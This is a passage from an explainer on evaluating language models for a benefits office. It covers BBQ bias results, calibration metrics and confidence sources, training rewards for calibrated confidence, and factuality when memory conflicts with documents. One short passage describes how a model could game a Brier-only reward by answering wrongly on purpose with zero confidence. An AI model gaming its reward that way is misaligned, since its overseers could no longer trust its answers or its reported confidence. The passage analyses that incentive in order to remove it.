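For BBQ, Si and colleagues put eight demonstrations in the prompt and varied the answers they contained. They then took the most stereotyped prompt and added an instruction to be fair.

| Prompt | Ambiguous accuracy | Disambiguated accuracy | Ambiguous bias score | Disambiguated bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
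| Balanced | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous, all "unknown" | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Ambiguous, all stereotyped | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 | 3.2 |
| Ambiguous, all counter-stereotypical | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 | 3.1 |
| All stereotyped, plus fairness instruction | 96.6 | 51.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The all-"unknown" prompt gives the best accuracy on ambiguous questions and a bias score of zero, but only because it makes GPT-3 answer "unknown" almost every time, even when the passage contains the answer. A program that always answered "unknown" would score slightly higher on the ambiguous questions and get the rest wrong.

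With the balanced prompt, which mixed ambiguous and disambiguated questions, GPT-3 did well on both kinds. Some of this success may come from a flaw in BBQ, where the correct answer is always "unknown" for the short passages and never for the long ones. When Parrish and colleagues tested people, they added decoy questions in case anyone noticed this pattern. They left the decoys out of the dataset, reasoning that a model with no prior exposure to BBQ could not exploit the pattern. But GPT-3's prompt contained eight examples, so the model could have picked the pattern up from them.

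When the demonstrations gave answers that went against stereotypes, GPT-3's bias score was still 23.6 in favour of stereotypes, almost the same as the 24.7 after stereotyped demonstrations. This is hard to explain if GPT-3 picks up the bias of its demonstrations, as Si and colleagues conclude, because the score should then have turned negative, as the Type 1 gap did in WinoBias.

The accuracy figures suggest another explanation, that GPT-3 may have learned from the demonstrations only to always name someone, and then relied on associations from its training to choose whom. All eight demonstrations in both prompts named a person when the passage did not settle the question, and accuracy on ambiguous questions fell to about 2.5% with both. Dividing each bias score by the error rate shows the direction of the guesses. Roughly 63% of the named answers fit a stereotype after the stereotyped demonstrations,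 and 62% did after the counter-stereotypical ones.

The scores for separate categories show the same pattern. The ambiguous bias score was 85.2 for disability, 75.0 for physical appearance and −0.2 for nationality with stereotyped demonstrations, and 82.6, 77.0 and 0.6 with counter-stereotypical ones. Si and colleagues also found that having demonstrations from a category didn't predict the bias score in that category. The explanation remains untested, but it could be tested by mixing counter-stereotypical answers with enough "unknown" answers to keep GPT-3 from guessing every time.

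### What the fairness instruction cost

The instruction listed kinds of social group whose members deserve equal treatment and asked the model to choose "unknown", rather than guess from a stereotype, whenever the facts were missing. Adding it before every question raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 2.6% to 96.6% but cut accuracy on disambiguated ones from 97.3% to 51.5%.

The figures are consistent with GPT-3 simply answering "unknown" much more often, whether or not the passage contained the answer, although Si and colleagues present the intervention as a new way to reduce bias. By the same division as before, about 78% of its remaining guesses on ambiguous questions followed a stereotype, up from 63%. This estimate is rough, because GPT-3 now guessed on only 3.4% of those questions, but it gives no sign that the guesses became more even-handed. The bias score on disambiguated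 questions rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.8. The experiment also can't show whether the appeal to equal treatment had any effect, because Si and colleagues did not test the two parts of the intervention separately.

Whether the instruction helps overall depends on how many questions are ambiguous. Let p be their share. Overall accuracy is 2.6p + 97.3(1 − p) without the instruction and 96.6p + 51.5(1 − p) with it. The instruction therefore gains 94.0 points on the ambiguous share and loses 45.8 points on the rest, and it raises overall accuracy when

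94.0p > 45.8(1 − p), which gives p > 45.8 ÷ 139.8, or about 33%.

Compared with the balanced prompt, the all-"unknown" prompt scores 3.1 points higher on ambiguous questions and 62.8 points lower on the others, so it scores higher overall only when p, the share of ambiguous questions, is above 62.8 ÷ 65.9, or about 95%. The balanced prompt also scores higher than the stereotyped prompt with the instruction on both kinds of question, so anyone able to choose the demonstrations would do better to balance them than to correct biased ones with an instruction.

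Suppose GPT-3's rates carried over to the benefits office and 100 of every 1,000 questions were ambiguous. The stereotyped prompt would give about 878 correct answers without the instruction and 560 with it. The balanced prompt would give about 781, and would beat the stereotyped prompt without the instruction only if more than 18% of questions were ambiguous. If the office chose on accuracy alone, it would therefore pick the stereotyped prompt without the instruction, even though the model would then guess from stereotypes nearly every time it lacked the facts.

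That choice treats all errors as equally bad. An unnecessary "unknown" sends a resident to a caseworker, whereas a stereotyped guess could put a false statement about them on file. If the office counts an error on an ambiguous question as three times as bad as any other, the instruction does more good than harm once ambiguous questions make up about 14% of the total. Neither figure can come from BBQ, so the office would have to choose the weight and measure the share of ambiguous questions in its own messages.

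### Scores of models in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports BBQ results for four of the company's models.

| Model | Ambiguous accuracy | Disambiguated accuracy | Ambiguous bias score | Disambiguated bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100 | 89.9 | 0.03 | −0.91 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 0.10 | −1.84 |
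| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 82.1 | 0.02 | −2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 0.55 | 1.77 |

These models almost never guess on ambiguous questions, so that half of the test now measures little. Nearly all their errors are on questions whose answer is in the passage. Sonnet 5 gets 72.4% of those right, less than GPT-3 did in 2022 with eight balanced BBQ examples in its prompt. Anthropic mentions no such examples, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Parrish and colleagues hired people to answer a sample of 300 questions, and individually they got 95.7% right, about the same as Mythos 5.1 if both kinds of question count equally.

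Three of the four models have slightly negative scores on disambiguated questions. Anthropic explains that the Mythos models are slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. If a passage says that the older of two people forgot everyone's names, such a model is slightly less likely to identify who forgot than if it had been the younger one. The effect is small, since a score of −0.91% means that 49.5% of the named answers fit a stereotype, compared with 50% for an even split.

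Bias scores, like generalisation gaps, should be read alongside accuracy. Sonnet 5's disambiguated score is closer to zero than Opus 5's, but Sonnet 5 gets about 10 percentage points fewer of those questions right. Opposite biases in different categories can also cancel out in an overall score. GPT-3's disambiguated score with the balanced prompt was 1.5 overall, but 18.8 for physical appearance and −11.6 for nationality. Anthropic's tables don't break the scores down by category. BBQ has also been public since 2021, so its questions, or at least its format, may have been in newer models' training data.

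Models can be more cautious on ambiguous questions without losing much accuracy on disambiguated ones. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tests two ways of reducing bias without changing the prompt, and reports less bias on ambiguous BBQ questions with minimal loss on disambiguated ones. Its BBQ tests cover only gender, nationality and religion. Mythos 5.1 also scored nearly 6 points higher than Mythos 5 on disambiguated questions, and no lower on ambiguous ones.

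### Testing decisions and quality of service

Parrish and colleagues warn that a low BBQ score does not show that a model is unbiased, and they consider BBQ unlikely to be a valid measure for a model that handles very different text. Most categories use 25 templates each, all about stereotypes in US English-speaking culture. A benefits claim differs from a BBQ question because it describes one person instead of two, and the assistant has to recommend an outcome. A model can answer "unknown" to every ambiguous BBQ question and still approve fewer claims from people with certain names, because BBQ does not test approval decisions.

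The office could check for unequal decisions with a paired audit, submitting each claim twice and changing only the name to suggest a different sex or ethnic background. Social scientists study employers the same way, by sending matching job applications under different names. Names matter because a real claim seldom states the applicant's group. Parrish and colleagues found that two of the larger models they tested relied on gender stereotypes more when choosing between names such as "Robert" than between labels such as "man", so a test using only labels can understate the problem.

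Suppose the office submits 500 pairs, and the assistant gives the two versions different outcomes in 45 of them. In 35 of those pairs it rejects only the version with the second set of names, and in 10 only the version with the first. The approval rates therefore differ by 25 ÷ 500, or 5 percentage points. If the names made no difference, the 45 pairs should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 35 to 10 would come up by chance less than once in a thousand audits. A caseworker who reads claims one at a time could easily miss this pattern, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own. The comparison works only if the swapped detail is irrelevant to the claim, so it would be wrong to swap ages when testing decisions about a pension that depends on age.

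To assess quality of service, testers have to compare how well the system works for different groups of users. Parrish and colleagues cite Thomas Davidson and colleagues (2019), who found that hate-speech detectors performed differently on tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. A model could handle one group's writing less well than another's without applying any stereotype to the people it reads about. Anthropic states that the quality of its models' output varies by language, so a resident who writes in Vietnamese may get a worse explanation of the rules than one who writes in English.

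Developers already use paired tests of reply quality to check for political bias. Anthropic gives its models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions, and another Claude model judges whether both replies in a pair have similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness and Mythos 5 scored 94.9%, although their scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions were nearly identical. The benefits office could build a similar test by having residents write the same question in their own dialects and languages, and asking caseworkers to mark the replies against the rules without knowing who wrote the question.

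## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

The office needs a confidence score for each of the benefits assistant's replies to sort those likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the reply is correct. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of the replies with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, 50% of those with a confidence of 0.5 are correct, and so on for every other value.

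Calibration is measured over many answers, because a single answer with a confidence of 0.9 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome proves that 0.9 was a bad estimate. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, but its scores don't help identify the wrong 30%.

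### Measuring 100 answers

Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.5, and 20 of those (50%) are correct. Its confidence is therefore 0.15 too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting each group in proportion to its size:

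ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.09

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more:

RMS error = √(0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0²) = √0.0135 ≈ 0.116

The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE computed on the same groups, so one system's RMS error is not comparable with another's ECE. Researchers often multiply both by 100, which would make this ECE 9.

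Real systems produce many different confidence values, so researchers group similar ones into bins, often ten of equal width. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 28 of the 40 less confident answers had been correct instead of 20. Those answers would then be underconfident by 0.2, and the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.17. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence is 0.74 and the accuracy is 0.73, so the ECE drops to 0.01 because the overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancel out.

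The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence and its outcome, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the original example, the 45 correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the 15 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, and the 40 answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 22.6 across 100 answers, so the Brier score is 0.226.

Part of that score comes from poor calibration, and the rest from how mixed the right and wrong answers are within each group. For a group with confidence c and accuracy a, the average squared difference is:

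a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

On the right-hand side, (c − a)² is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The refinement term, a(1 − a), is zero only when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. Averaged over the two groups, the terms are:

calibration = 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0² = 0.0135

refinement = 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2125

The terms add up to 0.226, and the RMS error is the square root of the calibration term. The split is exact here because every answer in a group has the same confidence, but it is approximate when confidence varies within a group.

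The formula also shows why the Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. Whatever a is, the score is lowest when c = a. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense contrast this with ECE, which a system can bring close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

Neither calibration error measures discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and no separation gives 0.5. The example has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 20 =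 900 pairs and ties in 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075, so AUROC is (900 + 537.5) ÷ 2,275, or about 0.63.

The table compares the assistant's scores with two alternatives for the same 100 answers.

| Confidence scores | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (original) | 0.09 | 0.116 | 0.226 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |

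A constant score of 0.65 has no calibration error but cannot separate right replies from wrong ones. Its Brier score is still only slightly worse than the original's, because the original's overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of its better sorting. A system that got every answer wrong with a confidence of 0 would have a perfect Brier score of 0, so a report has to give accuracy alongside the Brier score.

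### Where confidence scores come from

The length-corrected token probability combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. It takes almost no extra computation, because the software has already calculated those probabilities, but the score depends on wording. A model may assign a high total probability to one date but divide it between "31 March" and "the end of March", which lowers the score for each wording.

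To measure sample agreement, the software asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It returns the most common answer and uses that answer's share of the samples as the confidence. If seven of ten answers are "yes", the confidence is 0.7. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and counting identical answers works only when answers are short. A model that has learned an outdated income limit may repeat it in all ten samples, which gives the wrong answer a confidence of 1.

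Agreement in meaning counts answers as the same even when their wording differs. Suppose ten answers to "When must I renew my claim?" are "31 March" four times, "March 31" three times, "the last day of March" once and "30 April" twice. Exact matching gives a confidence of 0.4. If a second program, often another language model, groups the answers that mean the same thing, the confidence rises to 0.8. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed this kind of grouping in 2023, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call it a starting point for measuring confidence in longer text.

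Kuhn and colleagues measure semantic entropy, which is how widely the answers spread over different meanings. A simple version groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when all the answers agree in meaning and rises as they spread out. The ten answers score 0.72 when grouped by meaning and 1.85 when grouped by exact wording.

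One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number beside its answer, such as "80%". This verbalised confidence needs only one run and works with any model. But the number is generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt instead of the model's underlying uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

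Many providers of commercial models don't release token probabilities, but customers can still estimate confidence from sample agreement, agreement in meaning or verbalised confidence, which need only the model's text. The same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse. Preference training can also worsen the calibration of token probabilities. A calibration result therefore applies only to the source of confidence tested.

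### GPT-3's calibration in 2022

Si and colleagues tested token probability and sample agreement as measures of GPT-3's confidence on three sets of factual questions. GPT-3 answered from memory, with sixteen demonstrations in most prompts. On Natural Questions, they compared it with DPR-BERT, a smaller supervised system that finds relevant passages and extracts an answer from them. All figures in the table are multiplied by 100. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, is the Brier score each system would get if its confidence in every answer equalled its overall accuracy.

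| Questions | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | DPR-BERT | 36.1 | 29.4 | 33.5 | 23.1 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3, token probability | 40.5 | 18.9 | 23.3 | 24.1 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3, sample agreement | 40.2 | 14.3 | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3, token probability | 73.8 | 3.8 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3, sample agreement | 73.2 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
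| HotpotQA | GPT-3, token probability | 29.8 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 20.9 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3, sample agreement | 28.5 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 20.4 |

GPT-3 was better calibrated than DPR-BERT whether its confidence was measured by token probability or by agreement among samples. Sample agreement had the lower ECE on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while token probability had the lower ECE on TriviaQA. Most of the errors came from overconfidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, token probability had a worse Brier score than giving every answer the same confidence would have had.

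Adding demonstrations made GPT-3 more accurate but did not steadily improve its calibration. With 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 demonstrations from Natural Questions, accuracy was 37.0%, 38.3%, 38.8%, 40.5% and 42.8%, while expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.7, 13.4, 24.4, 18.9 and 13.4. Someone choosing a prompt by accuracy alone would pick 64 demonstrations, although two gave slightly better calibration.

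To test calibration under distribution shift, Si and colleagues replaced the demonstrations from each test set with ones from Natural Questions. The ECE fell from 3.8 to 1.6 on TriviaQA and from 25.0 to 24.1 on HotpotQA, but the Brier score on HotpotQA worsened from 23.5 to 25.2. DPR-BERT, trained only on Natural Questions, had an ECE of 33.1 on TriviaQA and 45.7 on HotpotQA.

The source of the demonstrations affected calibration much less than the test questions did. With the same Natural Questions prompt, GPT-3's ECE was about fifteen times as high on HotpotQA as on TriviaQA. A benefits office that measured a low ECE on simple questions about opening hours could not assume a low ECE on questions that combine income, residence and disability rules.

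### Releasing only the most confident answers

Selective prediction means releasing only the answers above a confidence threshold, and coverage is the share of answers released. In the 100-answer example, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 gives 60% coverage and raises accuracy from 65% for all answers to 75% for those released.

Si and colleagues ranked GPT-3's answers by confidence and measured accuracy at three levels of coverage.

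| Source of confidence | All answers | Top 50% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR-BERT, Natural Questions | 36.1 | 41.9 | 60.1 |
| Token probability, Natural Questions | 40.5 | 58.8 | 83.1 |
| Sample agreement, Natural Questions | 40.2 | 62.0 | 77.0 |
| Token probability, TriviaQA | 73.8 | 88.5 | 95.4 |
| Token probability, HotpotQA | 29.8 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

On Natural Questions, sample agreement did better than token probability at 50% coverage but worse at 10%, possibly because ten samples allow only ten confidence levels. If the model gives the same answer all ten times on more than a tenth of the questions, the score cannot rank those answers against each other.

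The HotpotQA row shows that badly calibrated scores can still rank answers usefully. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this ability, called discrimination, less useful than calibration in deployment, but that depends on the decision. If caseworkers have time to check 40 of every 100 replies, the office needs only the ranking to select the 40 least confident. If the office wants to release replies with a 90% chance of being right, it needs confidence scores that match accuracy. In the 100-answer example, it would release 60 replies expecting six errors and get fifteen.

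### Measurements of newer models

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the recent measurements come from outside researchers, who usually rely on verbalised confidence because they cannot see token probabilities.

In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter were about physical situations, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had answers that were nearly impossible to know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

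Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. Five models did worse than random guessing among four options with a confidence of 0.25, which gives a score of 0.1875. In the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was 0.121 with high effort.

The researchers conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge, partly because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That example is weak because Gemini's Brier score equals Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, and a Brier score reflects refinement as well as calibration. A better example is the study's one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. The tester got 70.5% right, against Gemini's 82.7%, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105.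 Giving every answer a confidence equal to overall accuracy would have produced a Brier score of 0.208 for the tester and 0.143 for Gemini, so the tester's confidence scores added more information.

The models were sometimes underconfident. On the questions about unknowable facts, many gave a confidence of 25% even though they guessed right more often than that. In a benefits office, underconfidence would send some correct replies to a caseworker unnecessarily, whereas overconfidence would let wrong ones through.

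Overconfidence is much more common on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported low accuracy and poor calibration for leading models when the exam was released. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives an RMS calibration error based on the confidence that models state. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the models behind some of the scores as of May 2026, and an older version lists those from 2025.

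| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.6 | 72 |

A calibration error of 51 points with an accuracy of 46% would fit a model that gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 97%. A more accurate model has less room for overconfidence but can still be overconfident. After an update in September 2026, calibration errors on the Scale Labs leaderboard ranged from 20 to 89 points. The model with the 20-point error had an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's.

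These figures probably overstate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions. The organisers accepted only questions that defeated several leading models, so even a model that is well calibrated elsewhere would tend to be overconfident on them. Some answer keys may also be wrong, and marking a correct answer wrong makes the model look more overconfident than it is. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions might be incorrect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* adds that the exam's calibration error measures the quality of probability estimates, not how often a model makes things up.

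An open problem in mathematics has no answer key, so a model can only estimate its chance of solving it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with differential equations. The model had to give each conjecture at least a 50% chance of being solved in one or two sessions. The researchers later removed eight that already had solutions and five without a clear true-or-false target.

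The model's average confidence on the remaining 87 conjectures was 0.617, so it would be expected to solve about 54. It solved nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from giving every conjecture a 50% chance. Under the earlier split, applied to the study's five confidence bands, calibration accounts for about 0.27 of the Brier score and refinement for about 0.08. In the 100-answer example, most of the score came from refinement.

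The model's ranking of the conjectures was more useful than the values of its estimates, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with those 17 but ignore the actual numbers. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes and some of the problems had similar proof strategies. Choosing problems with high estimates also exaggerates overconfidence, because if the estimates contain random errors, the chosen problems tend to be ones the model has overestimated.

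Even an accurate model's confidence may not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate model in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, but the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.09, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.40).

### Correcting the scores afterwards

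An office with a set of marked answers can correct confidence scores without changing the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, including histogram binning and temperature scaling. Histogram binning replaces the scores in each bin with the accuracy observed in that bin. In the 100-answer example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 stays the same.

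Temperature scaling adjusts all the scores with one number, the temperature. For a right-or-wrong outcome, it divides the logarithm of the odds by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. A confidence of 0.5 means even odds and does not change. This corrects both groups and reduces the ECE from 0.09 to 0. AUROC stays at 0.63 because the order of the scores does not change.

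Si and colleagues left out such corrections because they require extra labelled data. A correction can also go out of date. If new benefit rules reduce the accuracy of the more confident replies from 75% to 60%, the corrected score of 0.75 is again 0.15 too high.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a confidence q after its answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

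reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier term alone, it could. Adding the correctness term removes the incentive, and the earlier formula shows why. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

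p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximises its expected reward by setting q equal to p, which gives p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work in this formula because its penalties have no limit. With natural logarithms, a well-calibrated answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward, but trains the model to rate an answer it has already written, so the model has less opportunity to raise its score by answering wrongly on purpose.

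Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense, to measure its calibration on questions unlike those it was trained on.

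| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, verbalised | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, verbalised | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
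| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier, verbalised | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50, as expected if it always gave a confidence of about 100%. Adding the Brier term reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On mathematics problems, a separate training run reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

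Token probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA but an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it is reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer have very high probabilities. An office using a reasoning model could recalibrate these scores afterwards without changing their order. On the other question sets, however, the scores separated correct from incorrect answers less well than the verbalised confidence of the model with the Brier reward.

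The new reward improved calibration more than asking the model to reason about its uncertainty did. When the researchers told the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

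The calibration gained in training carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The trained model's average ECE on the other datasets was 0.21, seven times its ECE on HotpotQA but less than half the correctness-only model's 0.46. Its confidence scores could also be inconsistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidence scores for the different answers should add up to no more than 1. On the unfamiliar questions the totals often exceeded 1, as they would if the model gave "eligible" 0.8 in one run and "not eligible" 0.7 in the next.

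## Factuality: whether answers are true and up to date

Calibrated confidence scores let the benefits office estimate how many of the assistant's replies are wrong, but they don't correct those replies. A reply is factual if it is true when the resident asks. People often confuse factuality with three other properties. A reply is honest if it matches what the model's own information supports, faithful if it matches a document in the prompt, and up to date if it reflects the latest state of affairs.

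Suppose the income limit has dropped since the model's training, from $2,100 last year to $1,900 now. The office puts its new leaflet in the prompt, but someone has mistyped the limit as $2,900.

| Reply | True | Honest | Faithful to the leaflet | Up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The limit is $1,900" | Yes | No, a lucky guess | No | Yes |
| "The limit is $2,100" | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The limit is $2,900" | No | No | Yes | No |
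| "The limit was $2,100 last year" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the table, only what the model learned in training counts as the model's own information. If the leaflet counts too, the honest reply would give both figures and point out that they differ.

Wang and colleagues define "hallucination" as plausible text that is inconsistent with the input, the context or the facts, so one "hallucination rate" may measure faithfulness while another measures truth. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) points out that a model can answer correctly from its training even when the retrieved text lacks part of the evidence, so a correct answer doesn't prove faithfulness.

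### Can GPT-3 replace a memorised answer?

The easiest way to update a model's answers is to put newer text in the prompt. Si and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 would then answer from that text instead of from what it had memorised.

1. They asked GPT-3 about 36,000 questions from Natural Questions and 18,000 from SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, without any passages. They kept the 21,188 and 7,035 questions that it answered correctly, on the assumption that it had memorised those answers.
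2. For each of these questions, they took a passage that supports the right answer and replaced that answer with another of the same type. A passage about the Sydney Opera House, for instance, might now name the wrong architect.
3. They put the altered passage before the question. The prompt also held sixteen demonstrations, each with an altered passage and the false answer that matched it.
4. They counted how often GPT-3 retained the memorised answer, updated to the one in the passage, or gave some other answer.

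The baseline is T5, a smaller fine-tuned model, with results from Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2021), who devised the swapping method.

| Model | Questions | Retains | Updates | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (supervised) | Natural Questions | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| GPT-3 | Natural Questions | 4.5% | 85.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-3 | SQuAD | 7.1% | 84.8% | 8.1% |
| Text-Davinci-001 | Natural Questions | 7.2% | 57.9% | 34.9% |
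| Text-Curie-001 | Natural Questions | 14.8% | 40.0% | 45.2% |

Si and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 updates far better than the supervised model, T5, and larger models update better than smaller ones. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3's prompt contained sixteen examples of how to answer from an altered passage. The experiment doesn't show how often GPT-3 would have updated without them.

Every passage in this test is false. On the Natural Questions items, GPT-3's accuracy about the real world fell from 100% without the passages to 4.5% with them, and most of that fall counts as success. Si and colleagues use the false passages as a stand-in for news, which is reasonable for testing whether the model can take in new information at all. But a model scores very well by copying whatever it is given, so one that could tell a genuine update from an error would do badly. In the benefits office,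 a model that copied in this way would give residents the mistyped limit of $2,900.

### Conflicts between memory and documents

Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts between documents and from conflicts within a model's memory, which appear when the model answers the same question differently when it is reworded.

Newer models still follow a single document nearly every time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a one-sentence false answer before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.4% of the time. When it had already answered the question in the same conversation and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed, it switched less often, on 94.6% of the obscure facts and 71.0% of the well-known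 ones.

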